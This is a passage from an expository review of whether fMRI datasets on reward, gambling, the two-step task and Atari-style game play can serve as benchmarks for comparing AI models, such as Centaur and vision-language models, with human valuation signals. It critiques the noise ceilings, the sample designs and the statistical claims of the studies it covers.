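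The teams' maps agreed better before anyone applied a significance threshold. In the largest group of similar analyses, the average correlation between two teams' unthresholded maps ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. Across all the teams, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.52. After thresholding, the teams hardly agreed on which voxels were active. Using the same threshold and region definitions for every map did not remove the disagreement.

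A meta-analysis combining the teams' maps supported both effects of losses on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and both effects of gains in the equal range version. Most teams had reported no evidence for three of these four effects. The scans therefore seem to contain a value signal, but it is weak enough that a single reasonable analysis can easily miss it.

### Choosing a target signal

Optimistically, a benchmark might avoid the worst of this, because it fixes the analysis in advance and doesn't need anyone to declare a region active. NARPS already includes preprocessed scans, which about half of the teams used, so part of the standardising is done.

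But researchers still have to choose which brain signal to score models against. Different choices about head movement, smoothing or the boundary of the ventral striatum would produce different targets, and the ranking of networks might change with the target. In vision the signal is usually strong enough that such choices matter less. For valuation it would be safer to score every model under several analyses and publish the spread of scores. A trial run could build on the teams' existing analyses. Most of their maps are public, and *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* has already used those of 55 teams to study ways of combining results. However, these maps are for whole groups, and an encoding model needs each person's response to each gamble, so someone would have to rerun the analyses to get those responses.

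The noise ceiling is a more basic problem, because no one saw the same gamble twice. One could compare people with one another, since 54 of them saw each grid, but they differ in λ, so their agreement would understate how well a perfect model of one person could do. One could also treat neighbouring gambles, such as 28/7 and 30/7, as repeats. This would wrongly count the one-shekel difference in their value as noise, but that error is probably small next to the noise in the scans. Showing each person a few dozen gambles ten times each would have been easy and better than either method.

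### Datasets with more people

NARPS is large for a study of reward, but its 108 participants together completed 27,648 trials, slightly fewer than each person who finished the Natural Scenes Dataset completed alone. The best-known larger datasets have more participants but even fewer trials per person.

The Human Connectome Project, which scanned young adults in the United States, included a gambling task that more than 1,000 people completed. Participants guessed whether the number on a hidden card was higher or lower than five, and won or lost a small amount of money. They made 64 guesses, in blocks where they mostly won or mostly lost. The experimenters fixed the outcomes in advance, so the guesses did not affect them. The task measures how people respond to winning and losing, but participants never choose between options of different worth.

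The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study enrolled nearly 12,000 children aged nine or ten in the United States and has followed them since. Its reward task is the monetary incentive delay task, which has about 100 trials per session. In each trial, a cue shows whether a fast enough button press will win a large or small amount of money, avoid losing a large or small amount, or do neither. This is a reasonable way to measure anticipation of reward, but again the child doesn't choose between options.

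A smaller open dataset on self-regulation comes closer to valuation. It covers 103 adults who did nine tasks and answered a set of survey questions in the scanner. In one task they made 120 choices between $20 today and $22 to $85 after 19 to 180 days. In another they turned over cards to collect points and decided when to stop, playing about 81 rounds on average. The researchers recommend excluding 12 participants entirely because they did badly on most of the tasks. Other open datasets add social rewards, such as money shared with a friend or a stranger, but their tasks are also fairly short.

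| Dataset | People | Reward task | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARPS | 108 | Accept or reject a gamble | 256 gambles, once each |
| Human Connectome Project | More than 1,000 | Guess a card, win or lose | 64 guesses |
| ABCD | Nearly 12,000 | Press quickly to win or keep money | About 100 trials per session |
| Self-regulation dataset | 103 | Money now or later; card game | 120 choices; about 81 rounds |
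| Individual Brain Charting | 9 for these two tasks | NARPS gambles; learning which of two patterns pays | 256 gambles; about 24 minutes of learning |

*On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* describes this trade-off as common in large fMRI studies. Scanning is expensive and participants are hard to find, so large datasets often contain little data from each person and cover few brain functions. There is also no settled way to analyse them, so in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical analyses on data from 1,080 of the Connectome participants and published all the results. These analyses covered movement tasks, and a version for the gambling task would be useful here.

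### Why more people can't replace more trials

For an encoding model, data from 1,000 people with 64 trials each are much less useful than data from two people with 30,000 each, even though the larger group provides slightly more trials in total. This is mainly because researchers fit each brain separately.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Let n be the number of trials, p the number of features taken from the network, and r the ratio of repeatable signal to noise on a single trial, which is the s²/σ² of the earlier noise-ceiling example. If the features are independent and equally informative, and the penalty on the weights is well chosen, the share of a voxel's repeatable signal that the fitted model captures on new trials is about

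nr / (nr + p).

With r = 0.09 and 1,000 features, 64 trials capture about 0.6% of the signal, the 256 trials of NARPS about 2%, and the 12,780 trials of the photograph experiment described earlier about 54%. Real features overlap a great deal, so the true figures would be higher for the smaller datasets. With only 20 features, the formula gives about 54% for 256 trials as well, so one person's NARPS gambles could fairly test a model with a handful of quantities, like the learning rule or the loss-aversion equation. Researchers would have to compress a language model's full activity severely before they could test it fairly on the same data.

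A single set of weights fitted to everyone's trials together can't capture differences between people. The fine layout of brain activity varies from person to person, and in valuation tasks, so does how much people value what is on the screen. Each person's weights can be written as a group average plus a personal deviation. Adding more people makes the estimate of the average more precise but provides no information about any particular person's deviation. If the deviations account for half of the repeatable signal, a model fitted to the whole group can explain at most half of that signal, however many people take part.

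The network trained on scans of 720 people could predict responses in new people, which is some evidence that pooling can work. But those 720 had watched and listened to rich material, which gives a network thousands of different moments to learn from, while the ABCD task has only five cues. A network can produce at most five different patterns of activity in response to five cues, however many features it has, and many quite different networks could fit five average brain responses perfectly. Data from another 100,000 children would not help to tell these networks apart, so the variety of the options may well matter more than the number of trials.

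### A few people, many tasks

Individual Brain Charting, a French project that has been scanning the same small group since 2014, is an exception to the pattern of many people and little data from each. By its fifth release, it had up to 40 hours of fMRI per person at a resolution of 1.5 millimetres, with a target of 50 hours (Ponce, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Individual Brain Charting*).

That release includes the equal range version of the NARPS gambles, which nine people completed, all in the same order. The same people also did a learning task with two abstract patterns. One pattern won money 70% of the time and lost it 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. After a participant picked the better pattern five times in a row, each further trial had a 25% chance of swapping the two patterns' roles without warning. Participants saw each outcome, so this task produces the prediction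 errors that NARPS lacks. The money was symbolic in both tasks, which is a weakness in a study of what people want.

Earlier releases of Individual Brain Charting contain the Connectome gambling task, a delay task, a card game, and preference tasks with food, paintings, faces and houses. It is perhaps the best dataset for testing whether a value signal found in one task also appears in another task in the same brain. A network that matched a person's orbitofrontal activity for food and then also predicted it for gambles would be much more interesting than one that matched either alone.

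However, the project divides 40 hours per person among 67 tasks, an average of about 36 minutes each. The NARPS gambles got about half an hour per person, the same as in the original study. This breadth let Ponce and colleagues map many functions in the same brains, as they intended, but for fitting a network to valuation, the project has about as little data per person on any single task as NARPS. It does show that people will come back for dozens of sessions over several years. Spending just ten of the 40 hours on varied choices with real rewards, at one choice every seven seconds, would have produced more than 5,000 choices per person.

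### What many people are good for

The large datasets were collected mainly to study how people differ, for example whether adolescents whose striatum responds more to money take more risks. Such studies need many people and a measure that ranks them consistently. Researchers usually express this consistency as test-retest reliability, the share of the variation between scores that comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 means that a second scan would rank people in the same order as the first.

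The usual published average reliability for task fMRI is about 0.4. For the tasks in the ABCD study, including the reward task, average estimates are below 0.1, both within a session and across sessions two years apart. Reliability can be low even when the striatum responds to reward. If nearly everyone responds about equally strongly, the group average can be very robust while the ranking of individuals is mostly noise. This reliability also differs from a noise ceiling, which depends on how consistently one brain distinguishes between stimuli.

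Unreliable measures make real correlations look weaker, and large samples partly make up for this. Suppose the true correlation between a person's response to reward and their risk-taking is 0.3, and the measure of risk-taking has a reliability of 0.8. If the brain measure has a reliability of 0.4, the expected observed correlation is about 0.17, and researchers need around 270 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the brain measure's reliability is 0.08, the expected correlation drops to about 0.08, and they need nearly 1,400 people. ABCD is large enough to detect even the weaker correlation, but a study with nine people is far too small to reliably detect either.

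Wide data would also be useful, in a more limited way, for comparing AI models with people. A network that fits one participant well may have matched that person's peculiarities. With the 108 people in NARPS, researchers could test whether the match holds for both cautious and bold gamblers. They could also check where a model's own λ falls within the human range. That requires only choices, so it could include far more people than a scanning study could.

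## The two-step task scans and the Centaur language model

Accepting or rejecting a gamble takes one decision, but pursuing a goal usually takes several. The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues used for the 17 scans described earlier, is about the simplest experiment that involves a sequence of decisions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of people doing this task with the internal activity of a large language model. This comparison seems to be the closest anyone has come to the test that a valuation benchmark would standardise.

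### One trial of the two-step task

In a popular version of the two-step task, participants look for treasure in space. A participant first chooses between two spaceships, V and F. Spaceship V flies to planet M on 70% of trials and to planet S on the other 30%, and spaceship F does the reverse. She then chooses one of the planet's two aliens, who may have treasure. Each alien's chance of having treasure drifts slowly during the session, so she has to keep learning.

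Suppose she takes V, which makes the rare trip to planet S, and the alien she picks there has treasure. If she learns from reward alone, a strategy researchers call model-free, she will take V again because it led to treasure. If she plans using what she knows about the spaceships, a strategy they call model-based, she will switch to F because it is more likely to take her back to planet S. The "model" is her knowledge of how the task works.

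The learning rule from earlier shows how far apart the two strategies are. Say that she expected 0.5 from every spaceship and alien before this trial, and that her learning rate is 0.2. The treasure raises the alien's value to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. A model-free learner who gives the spaceship full credit for the treasure also raises V to 0.6 and leaves F at 0.5. A planner works out each spaceship's value from the best alien on each planet and the odds of landing there:

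V = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

F = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

After a common trip, both strategies favor the same choice. If V had gone to planet M and she had found treasure there, both would favor V. A person's choices after rare trips therefore provide most of the information about her strategy.

Many people seem to combine the two strategies. The standard account takes a weighted average, Q = τQ(planning) + (1 − τ)Q(reward alone), and adds a tendency to repeat the last choice. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also uses this account. Without the tendency to repeat, someone with τ = 0.5 would value V at 0.565 and F at 0.535, and would probably stay with V. She would prefer F only if τ were above about 0.71. Researchers estimate τ from a person's choices, as they do the learning rate. The estimate may depend partly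 on how well participants understand the task. Feher da Silva and Hare, who introduced a version with a story about magic carpets, argued in 2020 that people rely mainly on planning.

### Psych-101 and Centaur

Binz and colleagues built their language model, Centaur, from a dataset of human choices called Psych-101. To make the dataset, they transcribed 160 psychological experiments with public data into plain text by hand. For the two-step task, the text gives the instructions and then, for each trial, the spaceships on offer, the one the participant chose, the planet and aliens she found, the alien she chose and how much treasure she got. Each participant's whole session becomes one document.

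Psych-101 covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices, an average of about 178 per person. Much of it concerns learning and decision-making, including gambles, choices between money now and money later, and slot-machine games with changing payoffs, but it also includes memory tests and categorisation tasks. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset leans heavily towards Western, educated participants and leaves out experiments that are hard to put into words.

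Psych-101 contains no brain recordings. The scans in the same paper come from two separate studies, and Binz and colleagues used them only to test Centaur after training.

Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, with extra weights equal in number to 0.15% of the original ones. Binz and colleagues trained only the extra weights. They scored the model on how well it predicted participants' responses, and not on its predictions of the rest of the text, such as the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

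They then tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held out. It typically gave the choice a participant made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for established cognitive models designed for particular tasks. These percentages are converted from average log-likelihoods of −0.44, −0.58 and −0.56. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. On the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, which was not in its training data, the figures were about 60% for Centaur, 53% for Llama and 54% for the model that mixes planning and reward learning.

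### The comparison with two-step scans

The brain data came from a 2023 study by Feher da Silva, Lombardi and colleagues, who scanned 94 people. Each person made 300 choices over about 150 trials, for a total of roughly 14,100 trials. About 45 of each person's trials would have involved a rare trip. Sun and colleagues count 48 people who did an abstract version of the task and 46 who did it with a story. Centaur was not trained on either version.

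Binz and colleagues recorded each language model's residual stream before each choice and after the feedback. The residual stream is the list of numbers that every layer of the network takes as input and adds to. The researchers reduced these recordings to the components that explained 95% of the variance. The transcript given to the model contained the participant's own choices and rewards, so the model and the participant always had the same history.

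They estimated the brain response to each first choice, second choice and feedback, then averaged it within the regions of an atlas that divides the cortex into 100 parts, and within regions below the cortex such as the striatum. They fitted a separate penalised regression for each person and region on two of the three scanning blocks, and tested it on the third. Each regression was therefore fitted to only about 300 brain responses.

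Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama, a randomly initialised network with the same architecture, and a conventional cognitive model. They plot the resulting correlations for a range of layers on a scale from 0.20 to 0.40 but do not give the numbers in the text. Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama throughout, with P ≤ 0.001 in every pairwise test, and the cognitive model did substantially worse.

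The P values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Binz and colleagues averaged over 11,374 measurements, exactly 121 for each of the 94 people, so presumably one per brain region. Activity in different regions of the same brain tends to rise and fall together, so the measurements are not independent. A test on one average per person would be more convincing, though with 94 people a consistent advantage could well remain significant.

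### Whether valuation regions stood out

Centaur predicted activity best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the buttons. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur did well there because it is good at predicting choices. A model that can predict which button someone will press can also predict some of the brain activity involved in pressing it.

They also looked separately at regions that earlier work had linked to the task. Centaur predicted activity better than Llama or the cognitive model did in the accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, where the original study had found a reward prediction error. It also did better in the medial prefrontal cortex and in sensory and motor cortex. Training on human choices thus improved the match in valuation regions and in much of the rest of the brain. This is weak evidence for a shared valuation mechanism,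 because a general improvement in representing the task would produce the same pattern.

It is also hard to tell how much of any correlation reflects value. Binz and colleagues describe one regression per person and region, which apparently covered all three moments of the trial. If so, a network could score fairly well just by representing which moment it was, because a person sees different things when choosing a spaceship and when looking at treasure, and presses a button in only one case. Any language model that reads the transcript can tell these moments apart. The conventional cognitive model may have done badly partly because it contains values and prediction errors but no description of the screen or the button.

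Binz and colleagues give no noise ceiling for the two-step scans. Estimating one would be difficult because no two trials have the same history.

### The sentence-reading test

Binz and colleagues ran a second brain comparison to check that training on choices had not worsened the model's match to the brain in an unrelated setting. They used scans of five people who had each read 1,000 six-word sentences over two sessions, and they reused the original study's code, replacing its language model with Centaur and Llama. They predicted activity in the brain's language network, averaged over the five people, and this test did have a noise ceiling.

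Centaur's correlation with brain activity was 0.007 higher than Llama's when results were pooled across layers (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013, P = 0.045). The difference was not significant in any single layer. Neighbouring layers of a language model contain much of the same information, so pooling them adds less evidence than pooling separate experiments would. The result supports the conclusion that training on human choices did not reduce this correlation, but it is too weak to show that the training made the model more humanlike.

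### Does predicting choices show human-like processing?

Most criticism of Centaur concerns its success at predicting choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of its advantage comes from patterns in a person's sequence of choices, such as a habit of repeating or alternating. They found that Centaur outperformed the specialised cognitive models even without any description of the task. When they removed the choice history from other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models.

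Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took this further on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one condition they removed the instructions. In another they left only the sequence of choices, so the model saw a string of letters with no offers or rewards. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two of the four with only the choices. It still predicted significantly better with the full text, so it was using some of the information about the task.

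Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur went on predicting human choices, again better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. They conclude from this that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, but this result is less persuasive than their others. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a participant will do next, and the rest of the transcript showed a participant who was plainly not pressing J every time. Given that transcript, a person asked to make the same prediction might reasonably ignore the order too.

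The string of letters is a more serious problem for any claim about valuation. People do repeat their choices, and a good model of human choice should include this, but a model can predict a repeated choice without representing what either option is worth. This could also affect the brain comparison. A network that tracks past button presses can predict the next one, and with it some of the activity in motor cortex, where Centaur did best.

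Part of Centaur's advantage may also come from how Binz and colleagues set up the comparison. They fitted one set of parameters per cognitive model to everyone in the training data, then applied the model to new people. A cognitive model therefore used the same learning rate for fast and slow learners, while Centaur could adjust to each person based on their earlier choices. Fitting the cognitive models to each person's first few dozen trials would have narrowed the gap.

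Other critics point out that Centaur can do things people can't. According to a Kritik Bakis news article, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. It would also give reaction times of 1 millisecond when prompted. The digit result is striking because Psych-101 includes a digit-span test. It also matters for valuation, because a person in the two-step task can't remember every trial and presumably keeps some running estimate of what each alien is worth. A language model has access to the entire transcript, so it may make similar choices without keeping any such estimate.

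*Centaur: A model without a theory* concludes more broadly that successful prediction does not amount to explanation, even if a model behaved like a person under every manipulation. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Binz and colleagues take for granted functionalism, roughly the view that a system with the right inputs and outputs counts as having the right mental processes. It argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could receive the same score if they were judged only on behavior.

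### What Binz and colleagues can say in reply

Binz and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to these critics, but their paper contains evidence on both sides. In support of the critics, they tested Centaur without showing it the person's earlier choices, in two experiments on gambles and on choosing between money now or later. Centaur then only matched the specialised cognitive models, at about half of the estimated noise ceiling. With the earlier choices included, it scored well above the ceiling, which is possible because the usual ceiling assumes that a person's responses don't depend on one another.

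In Centaur's favor, it behaved like people in three of the tasks even when it was fed its own responses and so had no human history to copy. In a two-option slot-machine task it earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the two-step task some of its runs looked like pure planning, some like pure reward learning and some in between, as human participants' do. In another experiment, where people had to predict either human or artificial players in economic games, Centaur was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% about artificial players. Human participants had also predicted humans more accurately.

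The simulations are good evidence that Centaur has learned more than how to continue a string of letters. But they are evidence only about behavior, and a network that has learned what several kinds of participant typically do could also produce a mixture of strategies across runs. Binz and colleagues seem to have moved somewhat towards their critics. Pirolli notes that their preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition and that the published version was more cautious. In the published version, they describe turning the model into a theory as the next step.

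If behavior can't settle the matter, much of the evidence has to come from the brain comparison. At present that comparison uses one dataset for decisions and has no noise ceiling, and the best match is in motor cortex.

### NeuroCogMap and the same scans

Sun and colleagues also analysed these scans in their NeuroCogMap work. Their method breaks a language model's activity into many thousands of features, each active only occasionally, and groups features that respond to similar text. For Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, this gave 270 groups. They then used the activity of these groups in encoding models, first for the podcast stories and then for the two-step task.

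For the stories, they used recordings from the dataset with eight listeners described earlier. For the two-step task, they used only ten of the 94 people to save computing time, chosen to range from strong planners to people who seemed not to plan at all. In both cases, they compared their groups of features with other ways of representing the text.

| Features used to predict brain activity | Mean correlation, stories | Mean correlation, two-step task |
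|---|---|---|
| NeuroCogMap groups | 0.407 | 0.355 |
| Gemma2-2B activity, "standard" | 0.367 | 0.341 |
| Gemma2-2B activity, "context" | 0.361 | 0.344 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.219 | 0.339 |
| Word2Vec, a fixed list of numbers for each word | 0.158 | 0.205 |

The NeuroCogMap groups scored highest on both the stories and the two-step task. They were well ahead of BERT on the stories but only 0.016 ahead on the two-step task, a difference of about one percentage point in variance explained. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first averages over ten language regions and the second over the whole cortex. Even so, most of the two-step score seems to come from something that almost any language model picks up from the text. That fits the suspicion that these correlations largely reflect the stage of the trial, the screen or the button press. It would be hard to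 tell a good model of valuation from a poor one with a benchmark that used the scans this way.

Sun and colleagues analyzed the stories in more depth than the two-step task, which is a fair sign of the gap between research on language and research on valuation. For the stories, they asked which groups of features best predicted each brain region, whether the features and the region had similar functions, and which of the brain's large-scale networks showed the strongest match. For the two-step task, they report a single average per method. Their atlas covers only the cortex, so it leaves out the ventral striatum and the dopamine neurons of the midbrain.

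Sun and colleagues returned to choices to compare theories of decision-making. An AI system, guided by Gemma2-2B's internal activity, proposed additions to the standard mixture of planning and reward learning, such as letting τ change with uncertainty. They scored the results by AIC, a measure of misfit that adds two points for each fitted parameter. On held-out participants in two sets of choices, the new version scored 262.5 against 268.8 for the standard one, and 466.0 against 478.3 (lower is better), despite having 24 parameters instead of five. But an equation with 24 parameters can fit choices well for the wrong reasons, and they did not check whether its values or prediction errors matched brain activity better than those of the simpler version.

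Such a check looks feasible with the existing scans. Sun and colleagues describe the dataset as public, and Binz and colleagues preprocessed the scans themselves and extracted activity from below the cortex. Researchers could score models only on activity in the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex at the moment of feedback, and compare them with a baseline that uses only the button, the reward and the previous choice. Each participant made only about 45 rare trips, too few to provide much evidence alone, but all 94 participants together made more than 4,000.

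## The Atari gameplay scans

In the two-step task, people know the rules and make two choices per trial. Most goals take more steps, and people often have to learn along the way which actions help. The closest thing to a benchmark for this kind of goal pursuit is an fMRI dataset of 32 people learning to play Atari-style games, which Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) analysed in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*. The scans are public, and in 2026 two teams used them to compare the players' brain activity with recent AI models.

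### What the players did

The games take place on a grid of coloured squares. A player can move in four directions and press an action key, but has to discover what each kind of square does and how to win. In Zelda, she wins by collecting a key and reaching a door without touching the creatures that roam the grid. In Chase, she has to catch birds that flee from her. If a fleeing bird touches the carcass of one she has caught, the carcass turns into a predator that hunts her, so the order of the catches matters.

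Each person played six games with nine levels each, and the later levels added new objects or rules. A level lasted one minute and restarted after every win or loss. That makes 54 minutes of play per person, spread over six scanner runs of 566 seconds. The scanner took one brain image every two seconds, or about 1,700 per person. Everyone played the same five games, but the sixth was Plaque Attack for 11 people and Avoid George for 21.

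Players earned a bonus based on their best winning score on a randomly selected level, so they had a reason to try hard on every level. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), one of the two reanalyses, reports at least one win on 75% of the levels.

### A rule-learner and a reward-learner

Tomov and colleagues interpreted the scans using EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent, which Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. EMPA starts with general notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, and assigns probabilities to the possible rules of a game. If touching a green square ends the game, EMPA raises the probability of rules under which green squares kill. It plans by simulating sequences of moves under the rules it has inferred, and explores by seeking out events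 that would reveal more of the rules.

The comparison model, DDQN, is a type of deep Q-network. It has no concept of a rule. It takes in the screen and puts out one number for each action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now. Training reduces a prediction error much like the one introduced earlier:

δ = r + γQ′(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)

Here s is the current screen, a the action taken, r the immediate reward and s′ the next screen. The network selects a*, the action with the highest estimated value on the next screen, and Q′, a less frequently updated copy of the network, estimates the value of a*. This reduces the network's tendency to overestimate the value of the actions it selects. Of the two models, DDQN is the more obvious candidate for comparison with the valuation regions, since its outputs are values.

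Tomov and colleagues found evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents a theory of the game like EMPA's. When EMPA revised its theory, activity changed in the prefrontal cortex, the occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising objects. They propose that prefrontal regions send predictions to visual areas, which compute errors used to correct the theory. The finding concerns what players knew of the rules and doesn't show where the brain computes the value of a move.

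People also commonly cite the study as showing that EMPA predicts frontal activity better than DDQN does. That comparison now looks weak, because Botos and colleagues found seven errors in the original DDQN code. One error limited the network to two of its six actions when it explored at random. Another occurred when a saved version was loaded: the code restored the weights of the network's second copy but left random weights in the network that picks actions. Tomov is a senior author of this reanalysis, so the correction comes partly from the original team. The evidence for theories in prefrontal cortex doesn't depend directly on DDQN, but the original result provides little evidence about how well a properly trained reward-learner would match the brain.

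### From game frames to a brain score

In the other reanalysis, *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used models that take in both pictures and text. Their main vision-language model was Qwen2.5-VL, which has about seven billion parameters. They compared it with UI-TARS, which they call a large action model. UI-TARS is a related model trained further to operate computer interfaces and play games.

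For every two-second brain image, Oota and colleagues gave the model four frames from the player's game, taken half a second apart. They prompted it either to give its next action and the reason, or to give a step-by-step analysis ending in a recommended action. They then recorded each layer's activity at the last word or word fragment of the model's answer, which gave 3,584 numbers per layer.

Blood flow takes several seconds to respond to neural activity, so the encoding model used the AI model's activity from two, four, six and eight seconds before each brain image. A ridge regression set the weight of each delay at each point on the cortex. At full size, the regression had 14,336 weights per point, fitted to 1,365 brain images. Oota and colleagues fitted it on five of a person's runs and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until they had tested it on every run.

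| Model | Mean correlation across the whole cortex |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model, with prompts | 0.047 |
| Action model, with prompts | 0.045 |
| Vision-language model, frames only | 0.029 |
| Action model, frames only | 0.027 |
| EMPA | 0.013 |
| DDQN | 0.005 |

These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.047 corresponds to about 0.2% of the variance, though it is averaged over the whole cortex, much of which may have little to do with the game. Oota and colleagues also report an average of 0.148 for the vision-language model, apparently over only the points that scored above 0.05. EMPA's average on that measure is 0.112. Selecting points by their score raises every model's average, so the averages over the whole cortex are the better guide.

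### What the prompts changed

Prompts raised the scores by more than half, and Oota and colleagues tried seven other prompts to find out why. Scrambled words, questions about colours and requests to describe the scene gave correlations of about 0.006 to 0.029, no better than the vision-language model got from the frames alone. Asking which objects were hazards and which objectives gave about 0.040 for the vision-language model but only 0.029 for the action model. Asking for a single key with no explanation gave about 0.029 for the vision-language model and 0.055 for the action model, the highest whole-cortex score they report for any prompt.

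This rules out the possibility that just any text would have helped. The gains from prompting were on average two to two and a half times as large in frontal, parietal and motor-planning regions as in early visual cortex. But the two models responded too differently to the prompts to conclude that thinking about goals makes a model more brain-like, and Oota and colleagues decline to assign a separate meaning to each prompt.

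They also tested Qwen3.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model's activity at the end of its reasoning predicted brain activity poorly, at 0.012, compared with 0.031 at the end of the answer and 0.036 when averaged over all of the reasoning. Because the result depends so much on where the model's activity is measured, it is weak evidence about whether its reasoning resembles a player's.

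### How far the comparison holds up

Oota and colleagues held out whole runs for testing, so that similarities between brain images taken seconds apart couldn't inflate the regression's scores. When they compressed the model features to eight numbers to match EMPA's eight, the vision-language model without prompts still scored 0.021. A second pair of models gave similar results.

The study's conclusion that modern models beat reinforcement-learning agents is much too broad. The comparison represented EMPA by eight summary variables, such as surprise, expected reward and whether it had just changed its plan, which leave out the rules it had inferred and the positions of the objects. It represented DDQN only by the proportion of times it chose each action during a run, and used nothing from its hidden layers. Those proportions are constant within a run, so they cannot track changes during it,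 and a score near zero for DDQN was almost guaranteed.

The lead over EMPA is also less secure than it appears in the main figures. Successive brain images resemble one another, which can produce correlations with any feature that changes slowly. After a standard correction for this, EMPA's score rose to 0.024, while the vision-language model scored between 0.030 and 0.033 depending on the layer. The gap was still statistically significant, but it shrank from 0.034 to less than 0.01. In the uncorrected comparison, the two models' standard errors are 0.005 and 0.002. These would give a p-value far smaller than the 0.047 that Oota and colleagues report, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

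Scene content could account for much of what remains. Each game appears in three runs, so holding out one run still leaves other levels of the same game in the training data. A model that only identifies the game on the screen can then predict the average activity for that game. An appendix adds to this concern by describing the features as constant within each level, whereas the main text describes new features for every brain image. If the appendix is right, the features could not have tracked individual moves.

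Movement could also contribute to the gains. The regression had no separate predictors for button presses, and one of the action model's largest gains, 0.057, was in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. The model features also contained some information about what players pressed. A classifier using them identified the player's action with 34% to 36% balanced accuracy, compared with 17% by chance and 29% using EMPA's variables. Oota and colleagues acknowledge the possible role of movement and don't claim to have found evidence of motor planning.

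The main limitation for studying valuation is that the analysis covered only the surface of the cortex, which left out the ventral striatum and the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Oota and colleagues report results separately for 11 cortical regions, none of which is a valuation region.

### A stricter analysis of the same scans

Botos and colleagues dealt with several of these problems. They gave models from the Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek families a text description of the grid that listed objects by colour and position. Their regression included button presses, the game, the level and the time as separate predictors, and they counted only the part of the prediction that came from the AI model. They also corrected DDQN's code, tuned DDQN separately for each game and used the activity of its layers.

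| | Oota and colleagues | Botos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the brain comparison | 32 | 21 |
| Input to the AI models | Game frames | Text description of the grid |
| Point of measurement | After the model's answer | Before any answer |
| EMPA features | Eight summary variables | A vector representing its inferred rules |
| DDQN features | Frequency of each action | Activity of its layers |
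| Predictors for buttons, game and time | None | Included |
| Held-out data | One run at a time | One third of each game's levels at a time |
| Regions | Surface of the cortex | Cortex and striatum |

The language models still scored much higher. In visual cortex, the strongest reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement-learning agent stayed below 0.015. The gaps were smaller elsewhere, but the language models scored roughly ten times as high in every group of regions, including the striatum. Versions of the Qwen models with random weights did far worse, so the result depends on what the models had learned. EMPA's vector still omits its planning and exploration, so this tests EMPA's rules more than EMPA as a whole.

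Both teams used the same scans, but their scores cannot be compared directly because their analyses differ in nearly every choice that a benchmark would standardize.

Botos and colleagues found that the model's match to the brain scans changed little when they told it more about how such games work, or when they cut the history of the game to a tenth of its length. They conclude that the match comes from how the model represents the current state of the game rather than from planning or learning. This appears to conflict with the prompt effects that Oota and colleagues found. A likely reason is that they measured the model's activity after it had written an answer recommending a move, so their features also included the content of that answer.

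The models' own play also suggests that a model can score well on these scans and still be poor at reaching the goal. When the eight language models could reason and reread their reasoning, they won between 11% and 65% of the levels, and some learned new levels about as quickly as people. The median human player needed 62 steps to win a Zelda level for the first time, DeepSeek V4-Pro needed 54, and DDQN needed 23,940 on the levels it won. Without reasoning, the best of the eight fell from 65% to 18%. The brain comparison used input without reasoning, much like the condition in which the models play badly, and the model that best matched the brain was not the best player.

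### Why free play breaks the usual recipe

In free play, the player decides what appears on the screen. Five keys allow nearly ten million different sequences over ten steps. Botos and colleagues measured how soon players' moves diverge. On the first level of one game, 14 of 21 people had a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step. On nearly every level, almost all players had diverged within 10 to 15 steps.

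This rules out both usual ways of estimating a noise ceiling. There are no matching stretches of play to compare between people, and one person's second attempt at a level isn't a repeat of her first, because she has learned something in between. Botos and colleagues call a ceiling "intractable" on this dataset. So a correlation of 0.05 in the striatum could be close to the best possible score or far below it.

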